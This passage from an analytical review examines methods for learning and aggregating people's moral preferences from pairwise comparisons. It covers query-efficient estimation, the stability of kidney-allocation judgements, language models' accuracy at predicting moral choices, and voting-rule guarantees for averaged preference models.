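Learning about a population is easier, at least in theory. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) ask what a researcher can learn from very many people who each make only one or two comparisons. They represent each person by a weight vector θ of length 1, and the population by an unknown distribution over such vectors. Each question compares two outcomes and is represented by a vector q, the difference between their features. The person answers yes, choosing the first outcome, if θ·q is positive.

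One answer per person is enough to find the population's average weight vector. The researcher gives each person a question that points in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. For a person with weights θ, the answer is yes for exactly those questions that lie within 90 degrees of θ. If we average the questions on that side, their sideways parts cancel and the result points along θ. Counting each no as zero, the average has a length c that is the same for everyone and depends only on the number of features. With two features, c is 1/π, or about 0.32. Since everyone has the same c, we can pool the answers:

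average weight vector = (1/c) × average of (answer × question),

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. No step requires a model of any single person, or an assumption that weights follow a bell curve.

The average weight vector is enough to pick the outcome with the highest average score, because it determines the average score of every outcome. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted 1.3 million separate models and then averaged them, but a researcher who controls the questions can estimate the average without fitting separate models. With 22 features and noise-free answers, the typical error of this estimate would be about 0.26 with 1,000 people, which is large for a vector whose length can't exceed 1, and about 0.007 with 1.3 million people. Halving the error requires four times as many people.

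The method also works if people's choices have logistic or other symmetric noise. Noise makes c smaller, so the survey needs more people to reach the same precision. With two features and questions of length 1, logistic noise means it needs about seven times as many.

### Why one answer cannot reveal disagreement

If each person answers only one question, we learn nothing about how widely people's values are spread around the average. Imagine two populations that care only about whether the survivors are young or old and whether they are pedestrians or passengers. In the first, people's weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions. In the second, half the people favour the young and pedestrians equally, and the other half favour the old and passengers just as strongly.

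Any question divides the directions into two halves. In the evenly spread population, half the people fall on each side, while in the divided population, one camp says yes and the other says no. Both populations therefore split 50–50 on every question, so asking each person only one question can't distinguish them, however many people respond. The average weight vector is zero in both cases.

Suppose each person now answers two questions: whether to save a young person or an old one, and whether to save a pedestrian or a passenger. The two questions test directions at right angles to each other, and the line joining the two camps is at 45 degrees to both.

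| Answers | Evenly spread population | Two opposite camps |
|---|---|---|
| Young and pedestrian | 25% | 50% |
| Young and passenger | 25% | 0% |
| Old and pedestrian | 25% | 0% |
| Old and passenger | 25% | 50% |

Each question still splits the population evenly, but the pairs of answers show that the two preferences are correlated in the divided population. Some pairs of questions would not reveal the division. If the camps disagreed only about age, and people within each camp leaned slightly one way or the other on pedestrians, each of the four combinations would again have 25 per cent of the population. Researchers therefore need to ask different people different pairs of questions.

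Ge and colleagues use a population split into two opposite camps to prove that one comparison per person cannot identify the spread of opinion. The example also shows why the spread matters for decisions, because every outcome has an average score of zero, whether it leaves everybody indifferent or pleases one camp as much as it upsets the other. A later section discusses what a decision rule should do when the spread is known.

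The same approach helps with the puzzle from the opening section, where 75 per cent of choices favour the young. If everyone has a 75 per cent chance of favouring the young each time, independently, about 56 per cent of people will do so in both of two similar dilemmas, compared with 75 per cent if three quarters of people always save the young and the rest never do. The Moral Machine includes two dilemmas on age in a session, so its data could help distinguish these explanations, though the two dilemmas also differ in other ways.

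This only works if the researcher knows which answers came from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets for training language models typically don't record who gave each answer. Without an identifier, the researcher can't group a person's judgements together, even though that person may have judged hundreds of pairs.

### What two answers per person reveal

Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of weight vectors, however complicated it is. Reversing everyone's weights changes the sign of some properties of the population, such as its average weight vector. Ge and colleagues call these properties odd and prove that single answers determine all of them. Other properties, such as the spread, are even, meaning that they stay the same, and single answers give no information about them. But every even property can be written as a sum of products of two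 odd ones, and a pair of answers from the same person measures such a product. The odd and even properties together determine the whole distribution.

"Identify" here means that two different populations would give different answers if the researcher could ask everybody every pair of questions. A real survey can only ask a limited number of people, and the number needed depends on the property being measured. For the average and the spread, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Finer properties require many more respondents. With 22 features, the number that guarantees an accurate estimate of third-order properties, such as whether a population is lopsided, includes a factor of 23¹¹, or about 10¹⁵. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be lower. With three answers per person instead of two, the corresponding factor is only 22². In practice, a second answer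 per person makes it feasible to measure disagreement, but researchers who want to locate several small camps should still ask for more than two.

One graded comparison can replace the two ordinary ones. The researcher asks whether the person strongly prefers the first outcome. In the model, the person says yes if θ·q exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a third of the evenly spread population would say yes to any question of length 1. In the divided population, half would say yes to a question within 60 degrees of the line joining the two camps, and nobody would say yes to the others. Ge and colleagues prove that almost any threshold identifies the whole distribution, but they don't calculate how many people a survey would need. The proof also assumes that everybody means the same thing by "strongly", and comparisons were attractive because they avoided assuming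 a shared scale.

### Which assumptions moral surveys break

The first assumption is that people score outcomes by weighted sums. In their 2025 interviews, Keswani and colleagues found people using thresholds and changing their weights with context, although weighted sums predicted most of the choices in the kidney data. The failure of this assumption is probably the least damaging to a rough picture of a population.

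The assumption that researchers can ask any question is harder to defend. A random direction in 22 dimensions changes nearly all 22 features at once, but each group in a Moral Machine dilemma has at most five characters, so it can't include most of the 20 character types. Even if a website could display such a question, few people could take it in. Surveys usually vary one or two features at a time, and then the sideways parts no longer cancel. If every question varied only one feature, everyone who favours both young people and pedestrians would give the same answers about those features, no matter how much weight they put on each. Ge and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from a restricted set of questions. Until someone solves it, a researcher with an ordinary survey has to rely on a model such as Kim and colleagues' hierarchical one, which makes up for the missing information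 by assuming a shape for the group distribution.

Assuming that all weight vectors have length 1 is partly necessary. If people answer without noise, doubling all of somebody's weights changes none of their answers, so comparisons can't reveal the length. Setting it to 1 gives everyone equal influence on the average, including people who hardly care about any of the features. That may be fair, on the principle of one person, one vote, but it's a moral decision, not a conclusion from the data. Real respondents also differ in how consistently they answer. If the method treats them all alike, the less consistent ones affect the estimated average less, because their yes answers are spread more evenly over all directions.

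The theory also requires the respondents to be a random sample of the population, which the Moral Machine's volunteers were not. Asking each person more questions wouldn't correct that.

### When the choice model is false

Researchers will keep fitting weighted sums and logistic curves to people whose judgements don't follow them exactly, so it helps to know what those fits recover. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) answer this for the Bradley–Terry model in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The model requires the odds of choosing a over c to equal the odds of choosing a over b times the odds of choosing b over c. The odds in Freedman and colleagues' example with three imaginary patients nearly meet this requirement.

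When the odds do not multiply, no scores reproduce all the choice frequencies. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, fitting finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, where each pair of options counts in proportion to how often the survey compared it. If ω is the true frequency of a choice and p is the model's probability for it, the fit minimises the average of

ω log(ω/p) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − p))

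over the comparisons in the survey. When the model is true, this average can reach zero, and the mix of questions doesn't affect the answer for the pairs that people compared. When it is false, the researcher's choice of questions becomes part of the result.

For example, the respondent in the previous section's cycle preferred patient A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose the respondent makes each of these choices 80 per cent of the time, and compare two surveys. In one, the three pairs appear equally often. In the other, 45 per cent of the questions compare A with B, 45 per cent compare B with C, and 10 per cent compare A with C.

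| Choice | True frequency | Fit with equal shares | Fit with 10% on A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C | 80% | 50% | 67% |
| A over C | 20% | 50% | 80% |

When each pair gets an equal share of the questions, the model describes a person with firm preferences as completely indifferent. It does better with unequal shares on the two common pairs, which it gets roughly right, but it gets the rare pair, A and C, badly wrong. Testing it on more questions from the second survey would barely reveal this error, because it would predict 74 per cent of the answers correctly and the best possible figure is 80. But if a hospital mostly had to choose between patients like A and C, the model would predict only 20 per cent of those choices correctly.

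Pukdee and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes make the Bradley–Terry model true by design. If independent processes generate the winner and the loser of each comparison, the odds multiply as the model requires. This can work for training language models, where a developer may generate good and bad responses from different sources. It doesn't work in a moral survey, because the respondent decides which outcome wins.

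Active learning makes this harder because it also changes the mix of questions. The software picks the pairs that would be most informative if its model were true, so the fitted weights describe the person best on those pairs. A researcher who doubts the model should therefore reserve some questions for cases that resemble the decisions the machine will face, even if the software rates them as uninformative.

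## How well the learned models predict new judgements

A model's accuracy on new judgements depends on which judgements the researcher holds out for testing. The model might have to predict a person's other answers from the same session, the same person's answers weeks later, judgements on a new kind of case, or the judgements of people it has no data on. A model that does well on one of these tests may do poorly on another.

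Answers from the same session are usually the easiest to predict. The respondent's mood, tiredness and reading of the instructions affect all of them, so a model can do well by learning these temporary influences along with the respondent's values. But a car or hospital would use the model long after the survey, on cases no survey designer wrote. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) came closer to these conditions by fitting models to one session and testing them on later ones.

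| Study | Same person, same session | Same person, later | New kinds of case | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Simulated voters only | No | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Beat three simpler models | No | Future work | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues | No individual models | No | No | 76.8%, pooled |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Feedback improved predictions | No | No | No |
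| Cousins and colleagues | About 90%, days mixed | No | No | No |
| *Moral Change or Noise?* | Yes, days mixed | Yes, within two weeks | No | No |

"Days mixed" means that the training and test answers came from the same set of days, so no model in those tests had to predict answers from a day after its training data ended.

### How often people change their answers

People's own consistency limits how well a model can predict their judgements. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured that consistency in two studies of kidney allocation. Participants answered 60 comparisons a session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers meant three of these to be easy and three to divide people, and they shuffled the patients' positions and the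 order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 per cent for that comparison. The lowest possible value is 50 per cent.

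People made their usual choice about 99 per cent of the time on the easy comparisons, 90 per cent on the most divisive one in the first study, and 86 to 88 per cent on the three hard ones in the second. They therefore departed from it 10 to 14 per cent of the time on comparisons that divided participants, although the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent. Individuals varied, with a standard deviation of about 14 points on the hard comparisons, and only five of the 52 people never changed an answer.

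These figures are for judgements about kidney allocation. The Moral Machine hardly ever shows anyone the same dilemma twice, so it provides little comparable data. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, which used dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8 to 20 per cent of participants in that study reversed their judgement when they saw the same dilemma again.

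Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, average stability was 93 per cent across all answers and 92 per cent across those that took at least nine seconds. On the hard comparisons, people were slower when they departed from their usual choice, taking 11 to 14 seconds on average instead of 9 to 10. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either. The patients in one easy comparison differed on five features, as they did in the hard ones, and people were 99 per cent stable on it.

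The closeness of the choice had the most effect on how stable people's answers were. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' scores. As the random utility model predicts, people with larger gaps were more stable on the hard comparisons, with a rank correlation of 0.54. But they fitted the weights partly to the repeated answers, so erratic answers may have made the gaps look small. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by fitting the weights only to comparisons that were not repeated, and also found that people were less stable on close choices.

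A drawback of the close-call rule for choosing questions is that it picks the comparisons people answer least consistently. Some of that inconsistency may come from conflicting values, which a later section discusses.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a comparison with probability p, and each answer is an independent draw. Two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one, so the probability r of a match is

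r = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2.

If the person repeats the same answer 85 per cent of the time, r = 0.85 and p = (1 + √0.7) / 2, or about 0.92. The best possible predictor always names the usual answer, so it is right about 92 per cent of the time. More data about the person's values would not remove the other 8 per cent, which is noise in their answers.

Boerstler and colleagues' stability is the share of a person's answers that match their usual one, so it is already p and doesn't need the formula. A person who is 87 per cent stable can be predicted at most 87 per cent of the time, and any two of that person's answers to the same question match only about 77 per cent of the time. Treating 0.87 as r would wrongly raise the ceiling to 93 per cent.

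The real ceilings are a little lower than these calculations suggest, for two reasons. Stability is the share of the more common answer, so it can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59 per cent. The formula also assumes all comparisons are equally hard. If a person always repeats their answer on half of the comparisons and repeats it 70 per cent of the time on the rest, the average is still 85 per cent, but the ceiling is 91 per cent instead of 92.

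Existing models may already predict kidney comparisons almost as accurately as the stability of people's answers allows. Averaged over the six repeated comparisons, stability was 96 per cent in the first study and 93 per cent in the second. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted random forests to each person's answers, which were on average 91 and 89 per cent accurate. If the six comparisons were typical, accuracy could improve by only about five percentage points, which would help to explain why the more flexible rules in Cousins and colleagues' tests improved so little on a weighted sum. But the researchers chose the six to be unusually easy or divisive, so this estimate is rough.

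A model that doesn't know who is answering has a lower ceiling, because people disagree with one another as well as with themselves. The repeated comparisons in the second study show how much lower:

| Comparison | Always predict the most popular answer | Always predict the person's usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy ones | 99% | 99% |
| First hard one | 63% | 86% |
| Second hard one | 53% | 86% |
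| Third hard one | 72% | 88% |

Knowing the respondent does not improve prediction on the easy comparisons. On the second hard comparison, it raises the best possible accuracy from little better than chance to 86 per cent. Agrawal and colleagues calculated a limit of 80.4 per cent for predicting the most popular answer in the Moral Machine, so a model that knows the respondent could exceed that limit.

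Easy comparisons can also make a personal model look better than it is. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person, two people's models agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible comparisons in the first study and 78 per cent in the second, so one person's model would predict many of another's answers. An accuracy of 85 per cent is impressive only if the average person's model does much worse on the same comparisons, for example 55 per cent rather than 83.

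### Changed views or noisy answers

The ceiling calculation assumes that answers vary around a fixed view. Someone who favours patient A for a week and patient B for the next week has a stability of 50 per cent, but a model fitted early in the second week could predict every later answer. So it matters whether people change their minds or just answer inconsistently.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changes of view by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions. A person's logistic models from two different sessions agreed on 85 per cent of possible comparisons in the first study and 83 per cent in the second. For an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, agreement was 90 and 89 per cent, because 60 answers are too few to determine even a perfect rule exactly. The researchers took the difference as evidence that participants changed how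 they decided. But a real person with fixed weights and noisy answers would also have session models that agree less than the imaginary person's, so this comparison doesn't establish a change of view.

"Learning Moral Preferences from a Few Pairwise Judgements" also calls it surprising that a person's models from different sessions agreed with each other only about five points more often than with other people's models. Part of the explanation is that the comparison between people used models fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the comparison within a person used models fitted to one session each. Models fitted to less data disagree more, so the five-point gap understates how much people differ from one another.

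*Moral Change or Noise?* studied the question with a larger sample. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Each patient had eight features, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

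Keswani and colleagues used two measures to separate changes of view from noise. The first, response stability, is the measure that Boerstler and colleagues used. The second, model stability, is the agreement between models fitted to different sessions, corrected for chance agreement. Splitting participants at the median of each measure gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Model across sessions | People | Change over the sessions |
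|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but began with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed their weights a lot |

The 55 people with unstable answers and a stable model look like noisy respondents with fixed values. The 49 with stable answers and an unstable model may have changed their priorities in ways that the six repeated comparisons didn't reveal. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are harder to interpret. Sixty noisy answers about eight features will produce different weights each time, even if the person's values stay the same. The measure of weight change can't distinguish this noise from a real change in values, because it adds up the differences between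 consecutive sessions and so can only increase.

Timing gives better evidence of whether people's views drift or their answers are only noisy. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person disagreed more when the time gap between them was longer, as expected if views drift. With noise alone, a model from Monday would disagree with one from Wednesday as much as with one from the following week. However, the correlation between model stability and the time gap was only −0.12.

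Prediction errors also grew over time. For the 153 people who were unstable on both measures, models fitted to the first, third or fourth session made significantly more errors the more questions had passed since training. For models fitted to the second session, the increase was not quite significant. In a regression in the appendix to *Moral Change or Noise?*, the error rate of models fitted to this group's first session rises by about four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th later question. For the most stable group, the increase is about two points with one type of neural network, and there is no clear increase with another.

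The difference between groups was much larger. When the test answers came from the same days as the training answers, the error rate for the group that was unstable on both measures was 16 points higher than for the group that was stable on both. Some of this difference follows by definition, since the researchers grouped people by how inconsistent they were. Still, average accuracy can hide a large group of people whose answers the model predicts badly.

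Errors may also have grown because people became more careless as the survey went on. One could test this with the data, because each repeated comparison appears twice within every session. Growing carelessness would make people contradict themselves more often within later sessions, while a change of view would mostly produce contradictions between sessions. The published stability measure combines the two kinds of contradiction.

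Even when a person's priorities have really changed, it can be unclear which answers a machine should follow. Keswani and colleagues note that people who come to rely on fewer features may be tired, which would make their earlier answers a better guide, or may have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better. A machine can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone. Asking people may not settle the question, because their accounts don't always match their choices. The people with the most stable answers used few features but rated more features as influential.

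Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took just over eight days. The results therefore don't show how well a model would predict judgements after a longer gap, though a hospital might use the same model for years.

### Predicting new kinds of case

Kim and colleagues left transfer to other domains for future work, and none of the later studies in the table tested it. Their test comparisons use the same features and the same kind of decision as the training comparisons, with different feature values.

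Boerstler and colleagues' two studies show why transfer is hard even within one domain. Both describe kidney patients, but the only feature they share is how much life a patient would gain. The first includes child dependents, drinking and past crimes, while the second includes elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours and obesity. A model of someone in the first study therefore has no weight for waiting time. It could predict judgements about elderly dependents only if the analyst assumed that the person gives them the same weight as children, which may be wrong for some respondents.

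Predictions can also be wrong when a new case has a feature value outside the range covered by the survey. For example, a respondent may care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. If the survey's patients have at most two dependents, a model that uses a weighted sum can predict most of this respondent's answers. But if a hospital has to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with six, the model will predict a strong preference that the respondent doesn't have.

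A proper test of transfer would ask the same people about both self-driving car dilemmas and kidney allocation, fit each person's weights on one domain, and use them to predict that person's judgements in the other. Age matters in both domains, so preferences about it could transfer. The test would need to compare each prediction with one from the average respondent's weights. Most people favour the young in the Moral Machine, so a model could predict that someone would do the same when allocating kidneys without having learned anything about that person.

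### Language models and the average person

Developers train language models on a vast amount of text, much of it about what people think is right, so a model might be able to fill in answers that a respondent never gave. Predicting one particular person's answers is a different task from matching the average person's.

Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared 52 models with human averages. They gave each model between 5,000 and 50,000 Moral Machine dilemmas and calculated the same nine preferences that Awad and colleagues had measured in people. Proprietary models, and open models with more than 10 billion parameters, came fairly close to the human averages. Larger open models came closer than smaller ones, but newer versions of a model were not consistently closer than older ones.

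Many models exaggerated human preferences. In dilemmas between humans and pets, people spare the humans about 80 times in 100 (a difference of about 0.6 between how often they spare each group), while the GPT-4 models did so more than 95 times in 100 (a difference above 0.9). Some preferences were also the reverse of people's. For example, the GPT-4 models slightly favoured overweight people over fit ones. These models are from 2023 and 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

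A model that exaggerates the majority's preference represents the population less accurately, but it can predict individual answers better. If 80 per cent of people would save the humans, a model that gives that answer 80 per cent of the time matches the population exactly, but it predicts a randomly chosen person's answer correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A model that always gives that answer is right 80 per cent of the time.

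A model may also match one group's average judgements better than another's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' moral judgements vary with the language of the prompt and with the persona the model is told to adopt. It also describes criticism of Delphi, a model trained on 1.75 million moral judgements, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States.

### Language models and one person's answers

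A model can seem to predict individuals well when it has learned only the average answer to each question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates two measures that help detect this. The first checks, for a single question, whether the model's answers for different people rise and fall with their real answers. The second checks, for a single person, whether the model reproduces that person's pattern of answers across many questions. A model that gives everyone the average answer can score well on the second measure, since most people find the same questions easy and the same options attractive. It shows no ability on the first, because its answers don't differ between people.

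Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested how well models predict a person's moral judgements. They used data from 132 people who had each made 40 choices between kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. They showed a language model 20 of a person's choices and asked it to make the other 20 as that person would. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the 20 choices the language model was shown. The table shows results for five of the eight language models.

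| Predictor | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

Giving the eight language models the person's choices made four of them more accurate and four less accurate. The small network did much better than any of them, so the 20 choices did contain the necessary information. When participants could also choose to flip a coin, accuracy fell for every method, but the network's was still 76 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the best language model.

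The test uses 20 answers for three features, while Kim and colleagues had only eight answers for 18 features, so a separate network for each person would probably do much worse on the Moral Machine. The test also doesn't include a model fitted to the other 131 people, so it is hard to tell how much of the 82 per cent depends on knowing the individual. The language models failed at this task, but they date from 2024 and 2025. Much more capable ones have appeared since, and another prompt might have worked better, so the result does not show that current models would fail.

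Asking a language model the same question many times doesn't produce a varied population either. In another experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, 17 per cent of human answers differed from the majority's choice, while only 0.2 to 6 per cent of the language models' answers differed from their own most common choice.

Richer information about each person may help. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models given interviews with people predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The models' accuracy was 85 per cent of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers when they retook the survey. This is promising, but the survey doesn't consist of moral dilemmas, and the figure can overstate how close the models came to the best possible accuracy. If people repeat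 their answers to a two-option question 80 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of that rate is an accuracy of 68 per cent. By the formula above, a perfect predictor would reach 89 per cent, so the models would have achieved only about 77 per cent of the best possible accuracy.

For a person who has answered only a few comparisons, a language model's estimate of the average could still be a useful starting point. It could replace the group mean in a hierarchical model when there are no data from other respondents, and the person's own answers would then correct it. The correction would have to be strong where the language model exaggerates a preference or gets its direction wrong. Treating the language model's guesses as the person's own answers would be a mistake, because a few hundred guesses would outweigh 14 real answers and pull the estimate towards the language model's predictions for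 people in general.

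## Combining many people's models into one decision

A machine can carry out only one option, however many people's models it has. Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance and give the car a single set. Lee and colleagues keep the models separate and combine them by a vote on each food donation. The two designs can choose different options when people disagree, because averaging removes the disagreement before any vote.

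### One average for 1.3 million people

The third step of Noothigattu and colleagues' system replaces the N fitted weight vectors with their average:

β̄ = (β₁ + β₂ + … + β_N) / N.

The result is the summary model, a Thurstone–Mosteller model with β̄ as its weights. A car whose brakes have failed doesn't have time to evaluate 1.3 million models, but it can score a few options with one weight vector almost instantly. In the fourth step, the car picks the option x with the highest score β̄·x. Noothigattu and colleagues want it to do this only if it can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't determine what it should do.

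Ideally, the summary model would reproduce the mix of rankings that the individual models produce between them. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to compute the weights that do this best, so they match scores instead. They look for the weights β that bring each option's noisy score as close as possible to the average of the voters' noisy scores. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Since the noise in the summary model has a fixed variance of 1/2, the divergence depends on β only through

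(β·x − β̄·x)²,

which is zero for every option when β = β̄. But a variance of 1/2 is the noise of one person. The summary model gets the average score right and has no room for the differences between voters.

### Why so many voting rules accept the same option

Noothigattu and colleagues connect voting to picking the option with the highest average score. They treat the summary model's probabilities as shares of voters, so if the model produces a particular ranking of the options 33 per cent of the time, they count it as the ranking of 33 per cent of voters.

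The arithmetic is easiest in the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to each option's value p, then picks the next option from the rest in the same way. If a, b and c have the values 3, 2 and 1, the six possible rankings get these shares:

| a above b | Share | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Share |
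|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 33.3% | b, a, c | 25.0% |
| a, c, b | 16.7% | b, c, a | 8.3% |
| c, a, b | 10.0% | c, b, a | 6.7% |

In every row, the ranking that puts a above b is more common than its partner. Noothigattu and colleagues call this relation swap-dominance. Write π(σ) for the share of voters with ranking σ, and σ^ab for the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Then a swap-dominates b if

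π(σ) ≥ π(σ^ab) for every ranking σ that places a above b.

Under both the Thurstone–Mosteller and the Plackett–Luce model, a swap-dominates b exactly when a's score before noise, s(a), is at least as high as s(b). To see why in the Thurstone–Mosteller case, suppose that the two noisy scores come out as u and a lower number v. The probability density for a getting u and b getting v, divided by the density for the reverse, is

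e^(2(u − v)(s(a) − s(b))),

which is at least 1 when s(a) ≥ s(b). The other options' scores don't affect this ratio. So each ranking with a above b is at least as probable as its partner.

The theorem then covers any voting rule with three properties. The result of an anonymous rule doesn't depend on who cast which vote. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options in every ranking swaps them in the result. Under a monotonic rule, if a winning option moves up in someone's ranking, it still wins and no losing option becomes a winner. Most familiar rules have all three properties, including plurality (the option with the most first places wins), the Borda count and the Copeland rule (the option that beats the most other options by a majority wins).

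Suppose such a rule accepted b but not a in the election above. The ranking a, b, c has 33.3 per cent of the voters and b, a, c has 25 per cent, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. If these extra voters swap a and b, a still loses, because moving a winner up and a loser down can't help the loser. The same is true if the extra voters in the other two rows also swap a and b. But each ranking now has the share its partner used to have, so this is the original election with a and b exchanged. Since b won the original, a neutral rule has to accept a here, which contradicts a losing. So the rule can't accept b without accepting a, and the option with the highest average score is always among the winners.

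Guaranteeing only that an option is "among the winners" is weak, since a rule that makes every election a tie would satisfy it. Noothigattu and colleagues prove a stronger result for the Borda count and the Copeland rule, which select only options with the highest average score.

This also makes the two rules stable. If f(A) is the set of winners from the options A, and B is a smaller set of options taken from A, then

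f(B) = f(A) ∩ B

whenever B contains at least one of the original winners. In other words, removing losing options doesn't change which of the remaining ones win.

Ordinary elections can violate stability. Suppose one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. By the Borda count, x wins with 6 points to y's 5. Without u and v, which both lost, y beats x by 3 points to 2. A car that behaved like this might change its choice between two outcomes because a third, worse outcome had become impossible. A car using a summary model can't do this, because each option's score depends only on that option's features.

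### The average decides before the vote

The theorem shows that the voting rules agree on the summary model, which has already replaced the differing models of individual people, so the rules' agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The rules can choose different options when applied to people's own rankings. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three options in the order a, b, c, and the other 45 rank them b, c, a. Option a has the most first places and beats each of the others by 55 to 45, so plurality and the Copeland rule choose a. The Borda count chooses b, by 145 points to 110.

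Suppose each person's favourite scores 1 and their last choice scores 0. If everyone gives their middle option 0.5, the average score is 0.55 for a and 0.725 for b. The summary model picks b, and every rule covered by the theorem then accepts b. If everyone gives their middle option 0.1 instead, b's average drops to 0.505, and all the rules accept a. The rankings are the same in both cases. The rules no longer disagree because the averaging step has already settled the choice by the size of the scores.

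Those sizes are the least trustworthy part of a model fitted to 14 answers. In the earlier example of ten voters, averaging let one extreme weight of 5 on a feature outweigh nine weights of −0.3. If two options differ by one unit of this feature, the summary model therefore picks the option with more of it. A vote limits each person's influence. That option would lose by nine to one if each person's model voted for its preferred option, and would still get only about 44 per cent of the votes if each model voted with Thurstone–Mosteller noise.

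Kahng, Lee and colleagues write in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (2019) that the summary step comes "with possibly significant loss to accuracy". Two of the five researchers had helped design that step. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest reducing the loss by using a few summary models instead of one. Several models could represent large groups with different views separately, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all.

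*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extends the theorem to two weaker kinds of dominance. Option a majority-dominates b if at least as many people rank a above b as rank b above a. It position-dominates b if at least as many people put a first as put b first, at least as many put a in their top two as put b there, and so on down the ranking. Swap-dominance implies both, but neither of them implies the other. In the population of 55 and 45, option a majority-dominates b but doesn't position-dominate it, because all 100 people have b in their top two and only 55 have a there.

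Fioravanti and colleagues define a rule as efficient if, whenever it accepts an option, it also accepts every option that dominates it. For majority dominance, this condition is hard to meet in ordinary elections, because majorities can form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Well-known rules such as Kemeny and Minimax fail it. But if the model's majorities always put the options in a consistent order, one option dominates all the rest, and every efficient rule accepts it. The same holds for position dominance if it ranks every pair of options without contradiction. Fioravanti and colleagues also consider several noise distributions besides the normal, and find that many rules are stable in this setting.

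Fioravanti and colleagues hope that a designer could justify a machine's decision by citing the attractive properties of the voting rules that support it. This justification would be weak when all the rules agree only because a single model supplied the votes. The designer would still have to defend replacing the population with that model.

### What the Moral Machine test measured

Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much averaging the fitted Moral Machine models changes the decision. They compared the summary model's winner with the winner of a Borda count over the individual models. A full count over 1.3 million models would take too long, so they estimated it by repeatedly drawing a voter at random and then drawing a ranking from that voter's model. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the winners matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. In simulations with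 five options, where they knew the voters' true weights, the match rate rose to 93.9 per cent as they added voters.

These are good results for the averaging step, and they suggest that examples like the one with 55 and 45 people are uncommon in the fitted models. But the benchmark is a Borda count over the same models, so the test measures only what averaging loses, not agreement with people. If the fitting step had got everyone's view of age backwards, the two winners could have matched just as often.

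The test also doesn't show whether fitting 1.3 million separate models was worthwhile. A single weight vector fitted to all 18 million answers would be as quick to use in a car and would avoid the runaway weights of individual fits. Comparing its choices with those of the Borda count would have shown what the separate models added.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues fit one model to everybody's answers and applied it to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors with one another. An algorithm searches for the set of trades that gives the most transplants. When several sets tie, the standard algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily. For example, if one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A, only one of the two can trade with the first patient.

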